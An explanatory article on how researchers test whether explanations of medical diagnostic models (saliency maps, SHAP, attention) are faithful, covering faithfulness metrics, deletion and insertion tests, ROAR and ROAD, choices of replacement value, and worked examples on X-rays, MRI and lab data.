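# Testing whether explanations of diagnostic models are faithful: ablation, counterfactuals and synthetic controls

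## What an explanation of a diagnostic model claims

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes a medical image or a patient's record and returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a disease. A hospital sets a decision threshold according to how many missed cases it can accept, and a score at or above that threshold leads to an action, such as a radiologist reading the film first or a doctor ordering a biopsy. Most models for medical images are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a model reached a diagnosis, so developers often supply an explanation along with the score, such as a heatmap over the X-ray or a paragraph of reasoning. To test whether the explanation describes what drove the score, researchers remove evidence, change a finding, or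 build a case whose correct explanation they already know.

### The kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation in radiology is the saliency map, a heatmap that gives each part of an image an importance score. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) produces one by working backwards from the score for a disease to the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing that still has a coarse spatial layout. It then estimates how strongly each region in that layer contributed to the score. An attention map shows the weights a network used to combine information from different parts of its input. These weights are easy to over-interpret because the network has usually mixed information from each part with information from its neighbours before computing them.

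LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides an image into patches, hides them in many combinations, and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff to assign each feature its average contribution across combinations of the other features. Both methods work on blood results as well as images.

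Other explanations use medical terms. To test for an internal concept such as "spiculated margin" (the spiky edge of a suspicious lung nodule), researchers collect images with and without it, find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, and count how often a step in that direction raises the score. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes this method, which is called concept activation vectors. A written rationale is a text that gives reasons for the output. Its fluency isn't evidence of how the model reached that output, because a separate text generator that had learned from doctors' explanations could write convincing reasons with no connection to the model's computation.

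Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, split every explanation into evidence that comes out of the model and the meaning that a person gives it. The split is useful because only the meaning can be true or false. For example, a red patch over a shadow on an X-ray becomes a claim only when a reader takes it to mean that the model called pneumonia because of that shadow.

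### A hospital's tag

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with the disease scores higher than a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai X-rays. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view.

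The hospital is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of disease. A pneumonia network trained on films from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training films so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the gap nearly disappeared (0.739 against 0.732). These results don't show that the network relied on the token itself. When the researchers divided images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty, so information identifying the hospital was spread across the image.

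In the extreme case, a classifier's pneumonia score depends only on the token. A heatmap that marks the token is then faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the output depended on, but it is implausible because no clinician would expect pneumonia to show up in a piece of metal. A heatmap that marks the lung is plausible but unfaithful. A radiologist who saw both might well conclude that the token map came from broken software, even though only that map could reveal the broken classifier. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that the plausible but unfaithful map is more dangerous, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by eye.

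Saliency maps similar to the token map have appeared in practice. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that saliency maps for their COVID-19 classifiers often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show left and right. To test whether the markers affected the output, they swapped them between COVID-positive and COVID-negative films. The output changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

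Clinicians judge explanations by plausibility. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) drew on a study in which 30 neurosurgeons used a prototype for grading brain tumours. The surgeons checked whether an explanation looked reasonable and used that to decide whether to trust the model's suggestion. This is sound only if the explanation is faithful. Otherwise, a doctor may reject a correct diagnosis because the heatmap looks wrong. And if developers pick the explanation method whose output looks most sensible, they may choose one that makes wrong diagnoses look sensible too. Jin and colleagues therefore give priority to faithfulness, which they call "truthfulness", and do not treat the regions that physicians mark as the correct answer for a heatmap.

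Usefulness, meaning whether people do better work with an explanation than without it, is separate from faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe an imaginary text system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon do better because they learn that highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, yet every highlight misrepresents what the model used. Likewise, if doctors make better decisions with a heatmap, that does not prove the heatmap is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human opinions of the explanation or human labels of the right answer, since an explanation should be faithful whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

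### Three formulas and one film

"Faithful" has more than one meaning, though the discussion so far has treated it as having only one. This becomes a problem when someone defines it with a formula.

Write $s(x)$ for the model's score on case $x$, $R$ for the evidence that the explanation marks, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the case without that evidence, and $x_R$ for the case with that evidence and nothing else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two measures:

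$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R).$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the marked evidence is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the marked evidence is kept, so lower is better, despite the name.

In real data, a plausible explanation can score poorly on these measures. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME on seven datasets. In five of them, attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three in all seven. On film reviews, for example, attention scored 0.129 and LIME 0.187, against 0.058 for a random ranking of the words. The comparison somewhat favours LIME, which also computes its scores by altering inputs.

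A heatmap with a number for every feature makes a stronger commitment, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a measure to match. Let $\phi$ be the list of importance values and $I$ a perturbation, the amount that the tester subtracts from each feature. Then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

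The product $\phi^{\top} I$ is the fall in the model's score predicted from the heatmap, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the squared difference between the two, averaged over the perturbations, so lower values are better.

Redundant evidence in a film is enough to make the measures disagree. In an invented example, an X-ray contains a hospital token, the same hospital's lettering along the edge, and a white opacity in the lung. Without any of these, the model's score is 0.10. Either the token or the lettering adds 0.50, and both together add the same 0.50. The opacity adds 0.30, so the full film scores 0.90.

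| Marked evidence | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Opacity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Token and lettering | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Token and opacity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the opacity above the token, because removing the token changes nothing while the lettering still identifies the hospital. Sufficiency reverses that order, because the token alone restores most of the score. The two measures still disagree when an explanation can mark two items. Comprehensiveness then ranks the token and the lettering highest, while sufficiency ranks the token and the opacity highest.

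Infidelity can rank the same two heatmaps in opposite orders, depending on what the tester removes. One heatmap puts 0.30 on the opacity and zero elsewhere. The other puts 0.25 on the token, 0.25 on the lettering and 0.30 on the opacity, which are the values that SHAP's sharing rule gives. If the tester removes one item at a time, the true falls are 0, 0 and 0.30, so the lung-only heatmap has an infidelity of zero and the other has about 0.04. If the tester removes the token and lettering together, the true fall is 0.50, so the lung-only heatmap has an infidelity of 0.25 and the other has zero. Removing items one at a time therefore gives a perfect mark to a heatmap that doesn't show the model's reliance on the token and lettering. With a decision threshold of 0.5, that reliance would make the model flag every film from that hospital, including those with clear lungs, which would score 0.60.

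Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the explanation with the best possible infidelity score depends on how the test changes the input. If the test makes vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, the plain gradient is best. If it sets single features to zero, the best is occlusion, which hides one feature at a time and records the fall in the model's output. If it changes groups of features with a particular weighting, the best is Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. A ranking of explanation methods by infidelity therefore partly reflects how closely each method resembles the test.

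### The choices inside the word "faithful"

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each pick a different winner among three explanations of the same output. Their model has four features and no exotic behaviour: adding a feature never lowers its score. They then rewrote eight published measures in a single form,

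$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega)\,],$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ the set of comparisons with their weights, $\ell$ the rule that marks the model's response to each comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the way of combining the marks. Anyone who builds a test has to choose all three.

The choice of comparisons decided between the two heatmaps above, since removing items as a pair instead of singly reversed the result. This choice matters a great deal for images. Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting random scattered pixels may mean little, because the surrounding pixels keep most of the information, so they remove whole squares instead.

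The tester must also decide which response from the model supports the explanation. Comprehensiveness tests whether the diagnosis needed the red patch, so it rewards a fall in the score when the patch is removed. Sufficiency tests whether the patch was enough for the diagnosis, so it rewards a score that holds up when only the patch is kept. When the evidence is redundant, a small patch may be enough without being needed, because other parts of the image could also support the diagnosis.

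Measures of faithfulness also differ in how they aggregate results. Infidelity averages squared errors, while a related measure, faithfulness correlation, measures only whether the predicted and observed falls rise and fall together. Doubling every number in a heatmap leaves the correlation unchanged but raises an infidelity of zero above zero. This difference matters to someone who reads the heatmap as an amount of risk, but not to someone who reads it as a ranking. Any average can also hide one large error among many small ones.

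Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask which measure is right, because each measures a different quantity exactly. The phrase "accurately represents the model's behaviour" leaves open what the explanation is supposed to assert, so different measures can test different claims. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete". They list claims that a reader might attach to a highlighted passage, including that it supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision, that it contains everything that informed the decision, and that the model selected it before deciding.

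Explanations can mislead when nobody checks what readers take them to claim. Some text classifiers have a selector that picks out words and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers count the highlighted words as a faithful explanation by construction. But the selector can determine the answer itself and encode it, for instance in the positions of the words it highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the model's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone. For one such model on film reviews, it was right 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. They note that this does not prove the predictor used the pattern, but it does show that a predictor's seeing only the highlighted words doesn't guarantee that those words were the reason for its decision.

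If the general requirement does not determine which measure to use, the choice has to depend on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues work through the case of credit, where American law requires a lender who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 only when they occur together, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-type rule splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. The rule is therefore a defensible way to divide responsibility but a poor basis for advising the applicant.

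An auditor looking for shortcuts wants to know what the score depends on, and should remove suspicious cues in groups. A radiologist who wants to know whether the opacity justifies the alarm is asking whether the opacity is sufficient to trigger it. In the invented film it is not, because the opacity alone gives a score of 0.40, which is below the threshold.

This tolerance could let a vendor pick whichever of the eight measures gives the most favorable result. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their choices and reasons, which helps only if the choices are made before the results are known. Their scheme covers importance scores and selected evidence for a fixed model, but not tests that retrain or alter the model. Faithfulness is no easier to establish for written rationales. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says researchers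 can assess it only through proxies, whose results vary with the task and the model.

An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of case, rather than whether it is faithful.

### Remove, change, or build

The tests in use fall into three families, each used to answer a different question. Ablation removes or neutralises a region of the image, a value in the record or a component inside the network to test whether the output depended on it. The formulas above all belong to this family. A persistent difficulty with ablation is choosing what to replace the removed part with. An X-ray with a black square in it is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the score may fall because of the square and not because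 of the missing lung.

Counterfactual tests change one finding and try to hold the rest of the case fixed, to show what the model would have returned for the same patient if the opacity had been smaller or the marker different. DeGrave and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind when they swapped laterality markers.

Synthetic controls are data, or models trained on them, that researchers build so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They test whether an explanation method can find a known cause, so a failure can be attributed to the method. A pass shows that the method works on the constructed case, but how well it works on a hospital's own model still depends on how closely that model resembles the constructed case.

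## Removing image regions and input features

Comprehensiveness compares a model's score before and after a single removal. A saliency map ranks every part of an image, so the usual way to test one is to remove the image piece by piece in the order of the ranking. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko set out the two standard versions of this test, deletion and insertion, in *RISE* (2018). Deletion has five steps:

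1. Divide the image into pixels or patches and rank them by their importance in the heatmap.
2. Record the model's score for the full image.
3. Put a replacement value, such as black, in place of the top-ranked part (say 20% of the image) and record the score again.
4. Continue down the ranking until none of the original image is left.
5. Plot the score against the share removed and take the area under the curve.

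A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the score fell sharply early on. In the insertion test, the tester starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the regions from the most important down, so a large area is good. The same procedure works on a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in text, if the tester records the probability of the answer.

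In an invented example, a heatmap and a random ranking give these scores for one X-ray:

| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.515 |

The area comes from the trapezoidal rule, which counts the first and last scores at half weight:

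$$0.2\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2}+0.40+0.20+0.10+0.05+\tfrac{0.05}{2}\right)=0.245.$$

Shanklin and colleagues point out that the area gives the same information as the average fall in the score, which here is 0.90 − 0.245 = 0.655. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the heatmap's order flips the decision at the first step, while the random order takes three steps.

Published areas differ in whether higher or lower is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, removes the least important pixels first, stopping at 90%, so a higher area is better.

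### The random order

The area of 0.245 means little without the 0.515 for comparison. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, and interprets this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. That interpretation works only if the score starts near 1 and then drops sharply. If a model gives the full image a score of 0.30, the area will rarely be much above 0.30, however bad the heatmap is. Some models' scores also fall as soon as any part of the image is removed, which makes the area small for every ranking. A random order is a negative control for both problems because it changes only the ranking and keeps the image, model and replacement value the same.

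*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine. On one network, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.492, no better than the 0.480 for a random order. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across all layers, reached 0.221 on the same network. Without the random order, a reader would learn that rollout was better than Grad-CAM but not that Grad-CAM's ranking was no better than chance.

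Medical papers still omit the random-order control. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, ran deletion and insertion on 20 retinal photographs, five from each of four classes. The deletion area was 0.331 for glaucoma and 0.640 for cataract. They suggest that the glaucoma decisions depend on a compact region, which would fit the heatmaps' focus on the optic nerve head. This may be right, but they report no random order for comparison, and the model's confidence was low to begin with, averaging 0.651 on the test set and never exceeding 0.716. If the glaucoma images started with lower scores than the others, that alone would make their deletion areas smaller.

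The area under a curve also doesn't show where two curves differ. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compared a new kind of mask with occlusion on a classifier for medical scans. The new masks had the better area on both tests, but occlusion's curves were steeper at the start. The start of the curve matters most to a radiologist, who looks mainly at the brightest part of a heatmap.

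### Images the model never saw

The main weakness of deletion is that it produces images unlike any in the training data, such as an X-ray with a black square in it. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the tester has to fill the deleted region with other values. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of everyday photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Apparently it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of an image was blacked out, most of its labels were unrelated to the original subject.

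This can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four LIME explanations of ResNet-50's predictions. One came from the network itself, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from another type of network, and one was random. Removing the top-ranked patches changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four. The explanations were also affected, because LIME works by hiding patches. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight different fill colours, the explanations agreed with each other little more than random ones did.

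### Retraining and smoother filling

An early remedy was to train the model on images with gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a procedure called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Better heatmaps should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

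A random control shows how much of an ordinary deletion curve can be an artefact. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced in images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a network trained on intact photographs was right 0.5% of the time. A network trained on the altered photographs was right 63.53% of the time, compared with 76.68% for a network trained and tested on intact ones. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the strange look of the altered images. With retraining, three common methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

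ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each setting. A more basic problem is that the network tested at the end isn't the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a hospital's metal token and the heatmaps correctly mark it. After the tester removes the token, a new network can learn to recognise the hospital from the lettering on the film. Its accuracy stays high, so a faithful heatmap scores badly. ROAR measures how much the marked pixels matter for learning the label, while an auditor wants to know what one particular model used.

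Retraining also lets a network learn the answer from the shape of the removed region. If the heatmaps mark the left lung in left-sided disease and the right lung in right-sided disease, a new network can identify the side from the position of the blank area. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify small photographs into ten classes using only the outlines of the removed pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

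Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the fill harder to spot by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. This made the rankings of eight explanation methods more consistent. With a fixed fill colour, the ranking from removing the most important pixels first had no correlation (−0.01) with the ranking from removing the least important first. With ROAD's fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining no longer changed the rankings much, so the researchers dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

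*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) then showed that blurring a heatmap usually improves its result on both tests, even though blurring adds no information about the model. It improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, probably because a blurred heatmap removes solid blobs, which take out more of an object than scattered pixels do. Even without a heatmap, the shape of the removed area matters. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was right 71% of the time after the researchers removed a random half of the pixels, but only 28% of the time after they removed one random rectangle of the same area. A random control should therefore remove areas of the same shape and size as the heatmap does. Otherwise, a smooth heatmap will beat scattered random pixels even if it contains no information about the model.

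In medical images, filling from the neighbours can also restore the finding that the tester meant to remove. If the tester removes the middle of a large opacity, the fill comes from the opacity around it. Both tests are still in use, however. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses ROAD, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends either insertion and deletion or ROAR for checking one family of heatmaps.

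### Masking patches inside a transformer

A vision transformer lets the tester remove evidence more cleanly. It cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a token (a list of numbers), and combines the tokens through attention. Because it doesn't need a complete grid, the tester can drop some tokens without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one, and its own LIME explanation clearly beat the random one. Retraining made little difference. The method doesn't work on convolutional networks and can't remove anything smaller than a patch.

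Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this kind of removal with ordinary filling on breast MRI. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from a public challenge, labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and kept 116 for testing. Their model processes each slice of a scan with a vision transformer and combines the slices with a second transformer. It classified 57% of the test cases correctly, and its AUC for malignant disease was 0.81.

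They tested seven explanation methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the attention weights. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR also use gradients of the score for a particular class. For deletion, the researchers filled patches with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the scan, or they blocked the patches inside the attention computation. The black and white values lay far outside the range of real intensities in the test scans. These are the deletion areas for the random order and three of the methods (lower is better):

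| Replacement | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black filling, the best method is only 0.009 better than random order, and the confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the gap is 0.176. The heatmaps were the same in both tests. The result for random order changed most, because black patches disrupt the prediction wherever they are. The areas in the black row are also close to one third. That is the value to expect if the model returns much the same output for every blacked-out scan, since the probabilities of the three classes add up to 1 and the researchers gave each class equal weight in the average.

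In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the replacement mainly determines whether the test can distinguish any of the methods from chance. It affects the ranking of methods less strongly than they conclude. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM are the best two in every row, with overlapping intervals, and HiResCAM is the worst of the gradient methods in every row. Filling pixels with the lowest intensity in the scan gave a gap of 0.153, nearly as large as the gap from attention masking, so a pixel fill can also work. This is useful for anyone who has to test a convolutional network.

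The researchers also point out that last-layer attention and attention rollout are class-agnostic, which means that they produce the same map for "malignant" and "benign". Grad-CAM is class-specific and produces a different map for each. A deletion test records the score for one class, so it favours methods that produce a map for that class. To make the comparison fair, the researchers averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512, and Gradient Attention Rollout's rose to 0.409. Last-layer attention, at 0.407, was now as good as either. Much of the gradient methods' apparent advantage had come from using class-specific maps. A clinician who wants to know why the model predicted "malignant" still needs a class-specific map, but a benchmark that mixes the two kinds can't show which way of computing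 a map is better.

These results come from one weak model on one task. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, also found Grad-CAM the most faithful on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound when combined with a particular pre-trained transformer. But *On the evaluation of deep learning interpretability methods for medical images* reports a removal test of convolutional networks on X-ray and pathology images in which HiResCAM beat Grad-CAM for seven of eight models. The researchers had chosen a network design for which HiResCAM's values, but not Grad-CAM's, provably add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

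Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, found the same dependence in a larger test of 11 methods on three networks and ten medical datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first on a convolutional network and eleventh on a vision transformer. The ranking combines six measures, including stability, so it doesn't reflect faithfulness alone. A developer therefore has to repeat the test on the model that the hospital will use. Insertion and deletion also gave conflicting results. On the transformer, Grad-CAM had the highest insertion area, 0.525, but its deletion area of 0.138 was twice that of another method. The study tested only images that the model had classified correctly, which leaves out the misclassified ones, where a doctor most needs a faithful explanation.

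### Replacement values with a medical meaning

Black can indicate disease in a medical image, although it is a popular fill for removed regions because it seems to mean that nothing is there. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black patch at the edge of a lung may resemble a pneumothorax, in which air has leaked into the chest. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus. Low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent, which is itself the abnormality.

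They propose that a replacement should contain nothing the model treats as evidence of the disease, look like a real image, and stay close to the patient's own image. In practice, this means a healthy version of the same scan, which they produced with generative models. They used these images as the reference for Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. They did not use the images to fill gaps in a deletion test, but the argument for a realistic replacement applies there too.

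Filling a removed region with healthy tissue takes extra work, because someone has to train a generator and check that it removes the disease and changes nothing else. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that any fill that depends on the surrounding image suits only models that ignore the background. If a model relies on a hospital's token, for example, the token will still be in the background after the fill. The paper also proposes checking that an image made only of the replacement gets nearly equal scores for every class. A healthy scan will fail that check whenever one of the classes is "healthy". Healthy filling is therefore suited to explaining why a model reported disease, but it can't explain a normal result, because replacing healthy lung with healthy lung removes nothing.

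### When heatmaps move onto the tumour

Developers sometimes add a training goal for a model's heatmaps and then report that the heatmaps fall on the lesion more often. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such heatmaps are also more faithful. The researchers used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an added reward for Grad-CAM heatmaps that moved with the image when it was flipped or cropped. The second network's heatmaps shifted towards the tumours, although its training never used the tumour outlines.

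| Measure | Ordinary training | With the heatmap reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

After the extra training, the heatmaps agreed better with the tumour outlines on both measures. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, and the changes were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The study shows that a developer can't use better placement as evidence of better faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the extra training made the heatmaps less faithful.

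The results for single tumour types are odder than the averages. With ordinary training, the network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, though the brightest pixel of the heatmap was inside the tumour in only 7% of them. Yet the deletion area for these tumours was just 0.07. The network may classify them from their surroundings, which the heatmap correctly highlights. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset is predictable from anatomy and the choice of slice. Alternatively, the network may stop predicting "pituitary" as soon as any of the image is missing. The scores for meningioma, another of the three types, support the second explanation. Their insertion area was 0.96, which requires a high score almost from the start, when little of the image has been restored, and their deletion area was 0.69. The network may therefore classify damaged images as meningioma.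 Akter and colleagues don't report results for a random order or a fully replaced image, which would have helped to test this.

### Disease in either lung

Deletion can also fail when the replacement is perfect. Suppose a model scores an X-ray 0.90 if it detects an opacity in either lung and 0.10 if it detects none, and a patient has an opacity in each lung. As with the hospital's token and lettering, removing only one leaves the score at 0.90, so occlusion would give both an importance of zero.

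The film can be divided into ten regions, two of which contain the opacities, and the regions removed one at a time. A heatmap that ranks the two opacities first gets a deletion area of 0.22. A heatmap that ranks the left opacity first and the right one last gets 0.86, because the score does not drop until the final step. A random order averages about 0.65, so the second heatmap does worse than chance even though its top region is enough for the diagnosis. On the insertion test, both heatmaps get 0.86 because restoring the left opacity immediately brings back the full score.

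Reporting both tests helps to separate these cases. A good insertion area with a poor deletion area suggests that the heatmap highlights one sufficient piece of evidence but omits another. To find the omitted piece, the tester can remove the top region, compute a new heatmap for what remains, and repeat until the score falls. Testing every pair of regions is more thorough, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten regions to 4,950 for a hundred.

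Diffuse disease is an extreme case of redundancy. A cataract clouds the whole retinal photograph, so almost any part of the image can substitute for the rest. That could be why Abinash and Krishnamoorthy found a high deletion area of 0.640 for cataract. A bad heatmap would give the same result, so we can learn little about the explanation from the high area alone.

### Blood tests and heartbeats

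The deletion test also applies to a patient's record, with ranked features in place of ranked patches. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* extends the method to models that predict a quantity, such as days in hospital, where the tester can plot that quantity instead of a probability. Choosing a replacement value is as awkward as it is for images. A potassium of zero is impossible in a living patient, and the average potassium is plausible but may not fit with the patient's other results. A blank also carries information, because a missing result often means that no doctor thought the test necessary.

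Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data that resemble a small table of results. Each case has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\,\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four features carry the signal $z$. All 16 carry the disturbance $\eta$, which is about ten times as strong, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is random noise. The researchers removed the twelve features without signal first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all twelve were gone. They concluded that ROAR had correctly exposed a bad ranking and that ordinary deletion had not.

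As a test of faithfulness, the experiment supports the opposite conclusion. A linear model can use the weak signal only if it cancels the disturbance, and the twelve other features help it do so. The original model depended on them, and ordinary deletion detected this. The retrained model didn't need them because it could cancel the disturbance with the four remaining features. Doctors use some blood results in the same way. Albumin alone is little evidence of a calcium disorder, but a doctor may need it to interpret the total calcium. If a model makes this correction, a faithful explanation of it has to include albumin.

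*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to brain-wave recordings from people with and without autism, using random patterns as the control. It used one average heatmap for each group and emotion, so it tested group-level explanations rather than the explanation any one person would receive.

*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) tested eight explanation methods on two networks that estimate the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from an image of a single heartbeat. One network was given a plain trace, and the other was given the same trace with colour under the part that shows the heart's electrical recovery. The researchers altered the regions that each method marked as important and measured the fall in the predicted risk. Grad-CAM's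 median faithfulness was 0.003 for the colour network and 0.000 for the plain one, probably because its grid is too coarse for a thin line.

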